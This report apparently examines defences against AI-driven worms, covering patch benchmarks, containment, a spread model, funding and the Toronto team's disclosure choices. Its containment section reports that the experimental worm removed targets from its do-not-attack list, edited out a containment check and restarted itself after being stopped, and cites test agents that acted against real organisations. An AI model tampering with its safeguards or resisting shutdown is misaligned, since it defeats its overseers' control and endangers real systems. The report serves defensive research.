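Repairing software flaws automatically has been harder than finding them. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the best repair tools of its time produced a testable patch for only about 20% of real flaws. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools repaired roughly 9% of all the flaws. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which tested ten language models and several AI agents, the best approach repaired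 23%.

These figures are too old to show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Systems built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had already repaired many planted flaws in 2025. Researchers could usefully repeat the tests on real flaws with current models, including open-weight ones that a small organisation could run itself.

A patch can pass its tests and still leave the flaw open. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives the example of PyYAML, a widely used programming library. Its developers patched a flaw, but attackers could still exploit it to run their own code. Pillow, which handles images, and Django, which runs websites, have also had incomplete fixes.

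To check a patch properly, a tester runs the original exploit against the patched program, then tries variations that reach the same flaw in another way. The tester also runs the program's normal functions to make sure the patch hasn't broken them. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides 116 test cases of this kind for software that includes a language model.

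The variations matter especially against an AI-driven worm, which might try one of them after the original exploit fails.

Tests of code repair also leave out the reused passwords and badly configured services that no vendor can patch. An automatic tool would have to change an organisation's settings to fix those, and a wrong change could lock staff out of a system they need. Researchers should measure how often this happens as well as how many weaknesses the tool closes.

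### Containing and removing a worm

Many methods for limiting a worm's movement already exist, including segmentation. A "zero-trust" network requires users and devices to prove their identity for every request, even one from inside the network. Removing unnecessary programs from a machine gives the worm fewer ways in.

Research mainly needs to establish how extensive countermeasures must be and make them easier to run. An obvious next experiment would be to divide the machines on FakeCorp, the Toronto test network, into several groups and release the same worm again. The researchers could count the infected machines and the legitimate tasks that the divisions blocked. The second count matters because a hospital, for example, can't use a division that stops a scanner from sending images to the ward.

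Researchers could also test whether isolating GPU machines stops the worm on weaker devices that depend on them. The Toronto worm was designed to redirect questions to another GPU machine if one stopped responding. Defenders might therefore need to find nearly all of these machines, and nobody has measured how quickly they could do that.

Guan and colleagues' three lines leave out the large task of removing the worm and checking that it has gone. They had trouble with this in their own laboratory. In one run, excluded from the main results, they accidentally gave the worm the network's administrator passwords, and it spread very quickly. They tried to stop every copy but missed one, and the worm spread through the network again. In two other cases, the worm set its software to restart after being stopped.

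This happened on a small network that the researchers had built. A company with thousands of machines would find it much harder to be sure it had removed every copy of the worm. A useful removal tool would have to check each machine from outside, because the worm could alter any check running on a machine it controlled.

### A simple model of how a worm spreads

A simple model can show how these defences work together. Let R be the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it:

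R = a × v × p × T

Here a is the number of attempts per day, v is the share of targets that are vulnerable, p is the chance that an attempt on a vulnerable target succeeds, and T is the number of days before clean-up. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Take some invented inputs. An infected machine makes one attempt a day, a quarter of its targets are vulnerable, 40% of attempts on those succeed, and clean-up takes 14 days:

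R = 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 14 = 1.4

If 100 machines are infected at the start, they infect 140 more, those 140 infect another 196, and the fifth round adds about 540. If clean-up takes seven days, R falls to 0.7, and the fifth round adds about 17. With these inputs, defenders need to clean machines in less than ten days on average for the outbreak to shrink.

The values for a and p are at least plausible. In the Toronto experiment, each infected machine made very roughly one attempt a day, and about a third of attempts produced a new copy. But every machine there was vulnerable and nobody cleaned any of them, so we can't use the experiment to estimate v or T in a real company.

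| Term | What could lower it |
|---|---|
| a, attempts per day | Segmentation, decoys that use up the worm's time, isolating GPU machines |
| v, share of targets that are vulnerable | Finding weaknesses early, faster and better patches, removing unneeded programs |
| p, chance that an attempt succeeds | Zero-trust access, blocking an attack while it is under way |
| T, days before clean-up | Behavioural detection, alarms from decoys, reliable removal |

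Because the terms multiply, several small improvements can combine to bring R below 1. Suppose v falls from 0.25 to 0.20, p from 0.40 to 0.35, and T from 14 days to 12. Any one of these changes would leave R above 1, but together they reduce it to 0.84. This is a good reason to fund several kinds of defence, even if each shows only a modest effect when tested alone.

The model can also be misleading, especially about averages. Suppose owners clean nine out of ten infected machines in seven days, but the tenth is a forgotten TV box that stays infected for 100 days. The average T is then 16.3 days and R is 1.63, so the worm keeps growing. Research on devices that nobody looks after could therefore matter more than research on making a good security team slightly faster.

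Machines also differ in how useful they are to a worm. One that stores administrator passwords could give it access to hundreds of others, as the accident in Toronto suggests. The model also leaves out that a worm slows down as it runs out of new targets, and that it can spread further by reinfecting machines after a clean-up. The terms affect each other too. In a large outbreak, when a low T matters most, security teams would have more machines to clean than they could handle, so T would rise.

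R also doesn't measure speed or damage. A worm with an R of 1.4 might complete each round in hours or weeks.

### Realistic test networks

To measure these terms, researchers need test networks that resemble real ones. Most of the machines should be properly maintained, and the networks should have ordinary users, ordinary automation, working security software and people who respond to alarms. FakeCorp, which Guan and colleagues built because they found no suitable network to use, had none of these.

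Government test networks have had similar gaps. In April, AISI said that its networks had no active defenders or defensive tools and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute planned to add these features. Its Zero Energy network was much better secured, but still had nobody defending it.

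Results from different test networks are also hard to compare. If one team's detector catches 90% of attacks on its own network and another's catches 70% on a different one, the second detector may still be better. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes a common framework for measuring such evidence. A simpler first step would be for several laboratories to test on the same network. The Toronto team plans to release FakeCorp's test environment when its paper is formally published.

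Testing takes a lot of computing power. Comparing an undivided network, a segmented one and one with decoys, with 15 week-long runs of each as in the Toronto experiment, would take 45 weeks, or 15 if the laboratory could run three networks at once. The Toronto team had to share its GPUs between networks, even though each had only 33 machines. Fewer runs would take less computing time, but the number of infected machines varied by several from run to run, so a small benefit from segmentation or decoys would be easy to miss.

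### Containment that outsiders check

A realistic test network makes containment more important because it gives the worm more to use. The Toronto team blocked outgoing traffic by default, using barriers placed out of the worm's reach. When the worm tried to download software from the internet, another system supplied saved copies, so the worm appeared to be online.

Keeping the outer barriers out of the worm's reach proved sensible, as they held even when the worm tampered with two safeguards in its own code. One was a list of machines it was not supposed to attack, and the worm sometimes removed its next target from the list. The other was a check meant to stop copies from starting outside the laboratory. In early experiments, the check wrongly stopped some copies inside the laboratory, and the worm edited it out.

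Guan and colleagues reviewed their containment again after the experiments and found a small gap in the firewall rules. The gap would not have let the worm reach the internet, but an outside reviewer might have found it before the first run. They recommend that independent experts review a project's containment separately from its scientific results, and they want minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. Because the team missed a copy of the worm, reviewers should ask a laboratory to show that its shutdown works.

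Other laboratories have had more serious failures, including the Anthropic tests that reached outside companies' systems. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with open internet access. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public open-source software. AISI is one of the world's most experienced testers, so universities should not assume they will do better without help.

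### Records to study and places to use the results

Most researchers who want to detect AI agents have very few attacks to study. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that knowledge of how such agents behave in real attacks is "almost entirely lacking". They suggest that organisations already running honeypots start recording visits by AI agents, which would be cheaper than building new decoys.

Sharing the records is risky because they can contain working exploits. Roh and colleagues are withholding their attackers' full transcripts for this reason, and the Toronto team plans to give only vetted researchers access to its worm. Many detection researchers could use records of just network traffic and alarms, with the exploits removed. These would show what a defender sees without showing how to repeat the attack.

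Researchers also need to test models together with the software that runs them, because a defence that stops a model with basic tools may fail against the same model with better tools.

Finally, the research needs to produce results that someone will use. A university can measure how many attacks a detector catches, but it needs a hospital's help to learn whether the alarms interrupt patient care. In AISI's exercise, the engineers who ran the platform could judge the findings and fix the flaws themselves. Other researchers will need to find partners who can do the same, preferably before choosing what to build.

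### Will a defence work against the next worm?

A defence can work well against the Toronto worm and fail against its successor. For example, a detector that looks for the Toronto worm's unusual network ports would miss a worm that used common ones. The risk is greatest when the same team builds both the worm and the defence, because the team may design the defence around details that another attacker would change.

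Roh and colleagues designed their defence against one attacker, then tested it on a different attacker and on new tasks, which is a good way to check whether a defence works beyond the conditions it was designed for. Pasquini and colleagues tested their method on attack software or tasks that they had not used to develop it. Worm researchers could do the same by changing the language model, the tools or the network after development. A separate team should choose the changes and keep them secret until the final test.

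The hardest test of a defence, and the one that would give the best evidence, would use a worm that has information about the defence and is designed to evade it. But such a worm would also be more dangerous if stolen. Researchers could start with small changes to the existing prototype, and build a more evasive version only if those tests leave an important question unanswered and outside reviewers have approved the containment.

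Defences are also likely to last longer if they target something a worm can't easily do without. Any AI-driven worm has to reach new machines, so network segmentation should remain useful even if the attacks change completely. It also has to run a language model somewhere, so unexplained GPU activity is a better sign of infection than a particular network port. That sign will become less useful if small models improve enough to run a worm on ordinary processors.

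## Who pays for countermeasure research?

As of 6 December 2026, no public funder in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or the European Union appears to have a research programme aimed specifically at AI-driven worms. Governments fund broader work on AI and cybersecurity, some of which would help against a worm. AI companies contribute mostly by giving researchers free use of their models. The best-documented attempt to pay for new defences is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research.

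### Why the market pays for too little

A company that stops a worm on its own network also protects the organisations the worm would have attacked next, but those organisations don't pay for the protection. Suppose a worm would cost a company $20,000 a year on average, and would cost others $200,000 a year by spreading from the company's machines. A defence that removes the risk for $50,000 a year would prevent $220,000 in annual losses, but only $20,000 of that would be the company's, so the company probably won't buy it.

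In a study of NotPetya by Crosignani and colleagues, about 80% of the measured damage fell on the infected firms' customers. A firm has little financial reason to count its customers' losses when it sets its security budget, unless a contract requires it to compensate them.

Companies can also benefit from defences that others pay for. If enough organisations clean their machines quickly, an outbreak dies out, and those that spent nothing are safer too. Research has a similar problem, because competitors can copy a detection method once its inventor publishes it.

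A defence against an attack that hasn't happened yet is especially hard to sell. A vendor of ransomware protection can point to last month's victims, and an insurer can use past claims to decide how much to reduce premiums for customers who use the product. Nobody has such records for AI-driven worms. A hospital manager with a fixed budget will reasonably spend it on defences against the attacks that other hospitals are reporting.

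The market provides some of the needed defences. Organisations worldwide spend more than $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and some of what they buy, such as network segmentation, would slow a worm. The rise in AI-run attacks since September also gives vendors a reason to build better detectors. The case for public money is strongest for things that no single customer would buy, such as shared test networks, independent trials of vendors' products, and ways to clean infected devices whose owners do nothing.

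### Six ways to pay

| Way of paying | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Open questions, such as how to tell an AI agent from an ordinary script | Slow, and nobody has to use the result |
| Prize | Goals that judges can score | Entrants bear most of the risk of failure |
| Government contract | A tool that an agency knows it needs | The agency may ask for the wrong tool |
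| Company money and credits | Work that needs the newest models quickly | The company can set conditions or withdraw |
| Philanthropy | Subjects that governments and companies neglect | A few donors' priorities matter a lot |
| Standing response team | Acting during an outbreak | Easy to cut in quiet years |

Governments have funded work against worms in several ways before. DARPA founded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the Morris worm in 1988. In 2004, after several fast-spreading worms, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, gave $6.2 million to a centre in California that studied how worms spread and how to stop them. In 2017 DARPA announced HACCS, a programme in which contractors would build software agents to enter networks infected by a botnet and disable the malware.

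AI capabilities can now change substantially while a grant proposal is under review. NSF aims to decide on most proposals within about six months, so a researcher who applies in January 2027 might hear in July. By then, an open-weight model could be as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Funders could set aside some money for small, fast grants, or pay for work that doesn't depend on a particular model.

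Philanthropists can move faster, but they can also stop funding the field. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pledged $100 million to cybersecurity in 2024. At about the same time, the Hewlett Foundation, long one of the main funders of cybersecurity policy research, was ending its programme. Philanthropy is probably better suited to starting a neglected line of research than to maintaining a test network for ten years.

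### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds ambitious medical research. Teams had to build a system that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA put the total prize money at more than $29 million. It paid seven small businesses $1 million each to take part. In August 2024 it awarded the top seven semifinal teams $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). In the final a year later, Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively.

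The fullest study of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which has the same short title as the review of honeypot research. Many of its authors competed in the contest or helped run it, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the study. They are still frank about the systems' failures.

In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, including some used in healthcare. A working patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late answers earned less, and a team lost points if too many of its answers were wrong. The scoring favoured accurate repairs over long lists of possible flaws.

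Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, teams found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all 63, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which teams patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 patched.

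Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws using ordinary automated testing under ideal conditions, without a language model, so not all the flaws were difficult. Language models helped most when a flaw required a carefully structured input or when the system had information about which part of the code had just changed.

Many systems failed for mundane reasons. Two of the better ones stopped working partway through, and another ran out of memory and crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard methods would have finished in the top three. This limits the usefulness of prizes for funding research, since a small university group with a good idea could lose to a team with better engineers.

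Among the systems that submitted many patches, the more accurate ones still got about 16–21% wrong. Two other teams got most of theirs wrong, mainly because they sent bursts of bad patches for a few programs. Organisations would still need people to check the patches.

### What did each repair cost?

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of one successful step, such as proving that a flaw exists or writing a patch. Several steps, by several teams, could concern the same flaw, so the total cost per flaw could be higher.

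The presentation also gives the teams' total spending on computing and language models as $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched, 43 planted and 11 real. This cost is still reasonable for a serious flaw in widely used software, but it leaves out two years of salaries, which the teams paid partly from their prizes and partly with their own money.

DARPA was paying the $29 million in prizes for tools that people could use again, so cost per patch would be an unfair measure of the contest. Whether it was good value depends mostly on how much people used the tools afterward.

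### What became of the tools

All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software.

By the time this offer ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, exactly $10,000 per flaw. The article gives $10,000 as the limit per project, but the totals make more sense if it was the payment per flaw. The unclaimed $570,000 suggests that the teams were limited by more than a lack of money.

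Owners of power stations, hospitals and similar services have been slow to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the US health department, which arranged for the company to look for flaws in medical devices.

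The systems were also built for a contest, where they ran on many rented cloud computers and could use hundreds of dollars of computing on one program. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may want something that runs on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests include a category with a small computing budget.

By spring 2026 general-purpose models had become much better at the same job. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, reported far more flaws than the contest's tools had found. The finalists say their tools are cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which has a rival tool, said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 using Claude and get little useful information. A careful user can spend much less, though. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise on its own platform cost less than £1,000 in model use.

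The contest still seems to have been worth running. For a fairly small sum, DARPA got several working systems, a public record of how they failed, and teams that went on repairing real software. But these systems look for flaws in code, so they would do little about the stolen passwords and bad settings that helped the Toronto worm.

A prize for stopping worms could use a similar design. Each team would defend an identical test network against the same worm and lose points for infected machines and interrupted work. The organisers would have to pay for much stricter containment than a contest about code requires.

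### Budgets in the United States

The AI Cyber Challenge is over, and DARPA has not announced a successor focused on worms. The budget of ARPA-H, DARPA's partner in the challenge, may shrink. ARPA-H received $1.5 billion in 2026, and the administration requested $945 million for 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Only a small part of either sum would go to cybersecurity.

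NSF expects to award $60 million through its main cybersecurity programme in a round that closes on 25 January 2027, with grants of $50,000 to $1.2 million. This is a continuing programme rather than new money, and it covers subjects from privacy to cryptography. A team could apply for a worm project, but it would compete with proposals on all these subjects.

NSF's overall budget is also uncertain. According to AAU, an association of research universities, Congress rejected a proposal to cut it by more than half for 2026 and instead gave NSF $8.75 billion, a 3% cut. The Coalition for National Science Funding (2026) says the administration has again proposed deep cuts for 2027.

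CISA has far more money but spends most of it on protecting networks and helping victims. The 2026 spending bill gives it $2.6 billion, $268 million less than in 2025, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CyberScoop reported that the administration proposed a further cut for 2027, which one budget document puts at $707 million and another at $361 million, possibly because they use different baselines. A draft bill from House Republicans would provide $2.4 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

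The cuts matter because responding to an outbreak takes experienced people on the first day. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA plans to hire about 300 people to replace some of those it has lost. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the larger cut proposed for 2027 could mean 900 more layoffs.

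Congress may well reject that cut. CISA's temporary budget expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) quotes the incoming heads of the two homeland security committees, who want to reverse the cuts or speed up hiring. One of them, Bennie Thompson, also wants to extend a grant programme for state and local governments. Such grants pay for defences, which a small town probably needs more than research.

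These sums are small compared with what the government spends on its own cybersecurity. The 2027 budget request includes $12.2 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies, according to GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026). NSF's $60 million round is about 0.5% of that.

### Budgets in the United Kingdom

The UK has announced the most new money. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury promised £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws in infrastructure and across the economy (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports the combined £130 million for cyber defence.

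The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies. The fund could pay for worm defences if the government chose them as a challenge. Most of the rest of the Cyber Shield seems intended for using AI in defence rather than for open research.

The same package gives the AI Security Institute £120 million on top of the £240 million that, according to Out-Law News, the government had promised it in the 2025 spending review. The institute studies many dangers from AI, and the Treasury did not say how much of the new money would go to cybersecurity. In 2025 the institute also opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. The largest grant would pay for a small team for a year or two, but probably not for a large test network as well.

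The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, universities and companies, started in November 2024 with £8.22 million of public money. Its work is closely related to countermeasure research, but its budget was much smaller than those announced in October 2026.

### Budgets in Canada and the European Union

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's programme for outside scientists, and Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto worm project, co-directs that programme. Canada therefore has unusually good expertise on AI-driven worms, but the institute's budget averages C$10 million a year and has to cover all of AI safety. In 2022 the government also promised up to C$80 million to a group of universities for cybersecurity research, training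 and commercial development.

The European Commission opened funding rounds worth €145.5 million in June 2025. About €90.5 million was for research, including work on using generative AI in cybersecurity, and €55 million was for deploying defences, mostly in healthcare. This money came from existing EU programmes. The EU has also given its cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years to run the reserve of private incident-response firms.

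### Is anyone paying for work on AI-driven worms?

The closest public effort is in the UK, where the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than those the government is used to, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement does not state a budget for this work or mention worms. It also describes plans to extend two pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems.

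Intelligence agencies may be paying for secret research on worms. This research could help them protect government networks, but it would do much less for hospitals or security software makers that never see the results.

Work on detection, patching and segmentation would help against worms as well as other attacks, so the lack of a dedicated programme is less serious than it might be. The gap is in research that applies only to attacks that spread. A funder interested in ordinary break-ins has little reason to pay anyone to measure how quickly defenders can find every infected GPU machine, or to check that a worm is gone from a thousand computers.

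### How the sums compare with the cost of outbreaks

| Programme | Amount | New money? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes, 2023–25 | More than $29 million | New at the time, now finished | Finding and patching flaws |
| NSF cybersecurity grants, current round | $60 million | No | All cybersecurity research |
| CISA, 2026 | $2.6 billion | No, lower than 2025 | Protection and response |
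| UK National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Yes, October 2026 | Defensive AI agents |
| UK vulnerability centre | £70 million | Yes, October 2026 | Finding flaws |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million plus £120 million | The £120 million is additional | Testing and research on all AI risks |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | New in 2024 | Security of and from AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | New in 2024 | All AI safety |
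| EU funding rounds, 2025 | €145.5 million | No, from existing programmes | Cybersecurity research and use |

By Halstead and Righetti's damage estimates, the AI Cyber Challenge's prizes came to about 0.3% of the cost of NotPetya and 0.7% to 2.9% of the cost of WannaCry.

That comparison does not show that more research would pay for itself, even though it makes the research look cheap. The amounts in the table cover different periods and mostly pay for other things. Research can fail, and even a good defence would prevent only part of the damage.

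A rough calculation is more useful. Suppose a $100 million programme has a one-in-five chance of producing a defence that prevents 10% of worm damage for five years. If AI adds $1 billion a year to the expected damage, the low end of Halstead and Righetti's range, the expected benefit is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 5 × $1 billion = $100 million

The programme would just break even. At the high end of $10 billion a year, it would return ten times its cost. The chance of success and the 10% are guesses, and the damage estimate is for conventional worms. The calculation therefore mainly shows that a programme of this size could be worthwhile without being very successful.

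Governments have the same problem as companies, because much of the benefit of the research they fund goes to other countries. The UK produces about 3% of the world's output, so if the benefits were spread in proportion to output, a programme worth $1 billion to the world would be worth about $30 million to the UK, less than a third of its cost. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would gain around $250 million and could justify paying for the programme alone. Smaller countries have a good reason to share the cost of one large test network instead of each building a poor one.

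### Should AI companies pay?

AI companies can provide money and models much faster than most governments. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion, more than 16 times NSF's current funding round, though for defenders rather than researchers.

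To learn what attackers will soon be able to do, researchers also need the strongest models. A university can't train one, and the public version may refuse to carry out an attack even on an isolated network. And it seems fair that companies whose products make attacks easier should help pay for defences.

But credits are worth less to the recipient than cash, because they can't pay a salary or buy a network switch. Anthropic's April offer included 25 times as much in credits as in donations, although overloaded open-source volunteers mostly needed time to write patches. The company gives away computing that costs it less than the listed price, and gains users who may become customers.

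Credits can also affect what people study. In the AI Cyber Challenge, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one team used an open-source model in the final. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contest's rules, which gave teams little reason to spend time on a less predictable model. Relying on commercial models was sensible for winning a prize, but a defence against worms has to work in places that can't send data to an outside company. Researchers also need to study the open-weight models that worms would use.

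A company's priorities may differ from the public's. It has more reason to support research that uses its model to find flaws than research on whether its safeguards work or whether it should be liable for attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits to the UK's new AI laboratory, alongside £100 million from the government, but that laboratory works on biological threats. There may be good reasons for that choice, but it shows that company support need not go to the area with the largest gap.

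Relying on companies' models is also a practical risk for researchers. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models in 2026, anyone halfway through an experiment with them would have had to stop. Companies also retire old models, which makes it hard for another laboratory to repeat an experiment a year later.

The AI Cyber Challenge dealt with part of this problem fairly well. Several companies donated credits, but DARPA and ARPA-H chose the task and the judges scored the results. A research programme on worm countermeasures could do the same, using public money for salaries and test networks, and company credits for access to the strongest models. The funder should also guarantee researchers the right to publish results the donors dislike, and require them to test every defence against at least one open-weight model.

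## Should researchers publish offensive AI findings, and whom should they tell first?

The Toronto team told Canadian authorities about its research on AI-driven worms before publishing the results in June 2026, and it withheld the code and much of the design. Publishing the results was probably right. The weak part of the plan is access for other researchers, who need the withheld details to check the work and build defences. Six months later, the promised process for giving them access does not appear to have opened.

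### How the Toronto team handled disclosure

Guan and colleagues found that existing procedures didn't fit research like theirs, so the institutions involved had to design new ones. The team worked with the university's research and information-security offices, and with Canadian authorities, to keep the experiments safe. Before publishing, it shared its findings with what its website calls "the appropriate national science, security and defence bodies" and asked how to release them without helping attackers. It also significantly revised the manuscript to remove details that attackers could use.

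The tests of the worm included security flaws that became public only in May 2026, and the paper came out on 2 June. The government bodies therefore either had at most about a month with the final results before publication or gave their advice on an earlier version.

This table shows what the team released. The last two columns are rough judgements of how useful each item would be.

| Information | What the team did | Use to someone checking the result | Use to an attacker |
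|---|---|---|---|
| Infection counts and reasons for failure | Published | Large | Small |
| Weaknesses planted on the test network | Published | Large | Small, since all were already public |
| Name of the language model | Withheld | Large | Some |
| Design of the agent and its tools | Published in outline, with key parts removed | Large | Large |
| Working code | Withheld, with vetted access planned | Very large | Very large |

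The team has not said which government bodies it told or what they advised. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone in government wanted more removed, or whether the team followed all the advice. Another university that wanted to copy the process would not know whom to call. There may be good reasons to keep the advice secret, but naming the bodies would not help anyone build a worm.

The status of the plan for vetted access is also unclear. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had already established a vetting process, but according to both the paper and the laboratory's website, the team was still setting it up with the university. As of 6 December 2026, neither the team nor the university appears to have announced that the process is open, who would qualify or what conditions they would have to accept.

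### The team's reasons for publishing

Guan and colleagues published their findings for three main reasons. They thought others, including criminals and states, were probably doing similar work. They wanted defenders to have time to prepare. And they thought the policy debate had wrongly dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to be a serious threat. On its website, the laboratory calls keeping the findings secret "unethical".

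Other researchers were doing similar work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research the month before, names the models it used and links to a public code repository. In March, according to iTnews, researchers from five universities in China and Singapore published ClawWorm, an attack that spreads from one AI agent to another. Another team built a worm that uses an AI agent to attack cloud networks and described it in a 2026 fwd:cloudsec conference talk, *What Building an AI Worm Taught Us About Stopping One*.

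The evidence about criminals is much weaker. In U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot says it is well understood that such efforts are under way behind closed doors, but the article gives no example. Mike Wilkes, security chief at the vendor Aikido Security, thinks it is safe to presume that attackers have had the same idea (TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*). His assumption is sensible for planning but isn't evidence that attackers have built anything.

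The case for publishing also depends on who the other people are. If they were academics about to publish the same result, defenders would soon have got the warning anyway, so the Toronto paper did little good or harm. The case is much stronger if they were criminals or spies, because then nobody else would have warned defenders.

The point about small models is the most convincing of the three. Many experts had assumed that open-weight models were not powerful enough to drive a worm, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Several published tests seemed to support that assumption. Governments needed to know it was wrong because some laws cover only the largest models. The team could correct the assumption without publishing a complete design.

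### How useful was the warning?

Security specialists disagreed about how much the paper added. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, thought it should be a wake-up call, while Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln called it "an important warning sign rather than a surprise" (Goldman 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also used the phrase "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie was not on the team but had given feedback on the manuscript, so his view is not fully independent.

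Organisations already had most of the advice that follows from the paper, so the warning could help mainly by getting them to act sooner.

Some of the publicity may have discouraged defenders. Papernot told the New York Times that defending against the worm takes "a perfectly secure system", but his laboratory's website says even basic network segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. A hospital manager who read only the first statement could reasonably conclude that nothing affordable would help.

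Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, made a similar complaint in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026). He thought the team was doing exactly what academics should do, but called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". By September, Papernot was putting more emphasis on ordinary security, saying in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026) that investing in the basics would be easier than hoping for a sophisticated AI defence.

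### Does publication help attackers more?

The paper may have encouraged people to build their own worms. A criminal who knows that a free model on a single GPU can drive a worm has a reason to keep working on a failing design, and redacting details from the paper can't remove that knowledge.

Sometimes a hint is enough for others to work out an undisclosed flaw. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates domain names into network addresses. He persuaded the main software makers to release patches together on 8 July and asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days. One of them guessed the flaw within two weeks, and working exploits appeared days later.

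An AI-driven worm is harder to reconstruct than a single flaw. Guan and colleagues had to work out how to keep a small, error-prone model on task for days, and they withheld much of what they learned. Their redactions will probably delay imitators but not stop them, and the delay will shrink as AI models get better at helping people write such software.

A delay can still be very valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would take 24 months to build such a worm if nobody published anything, 18 months with the redacted paper and three months with the code. If defenders start preparing when the paper comes out, they have 18 months if it is redacted and three if it includes the code. If nobody publishes, they may have no warning.

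On these numbers, the redacted paper is the best choice, but only if defenders use the time. If they do nothing for 18 months, the paper's only effect is to bring the worm forward by six months. This is a realistic worry, because the English health service failed to install one patch in the two months before WannaCry.

Events since June don't settle the matter. The attacks authorities reported in the autumn did not involve software like Toronto's, so there is no good reason to blame them on the paper. Nobody has reported an AI-driven worm in the wild, but six months may be too short for an imitator to build one.

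### What redaction costs

Redaction makes mistakes harder to find. Readers can catch the paper's error about the share of machines taken over because the counts are public, but nobody outside the team can look for similar mistakes in the parts it withheld. Those parts include the software around the model, and someone else should check whether that software explains most of the worm's success.

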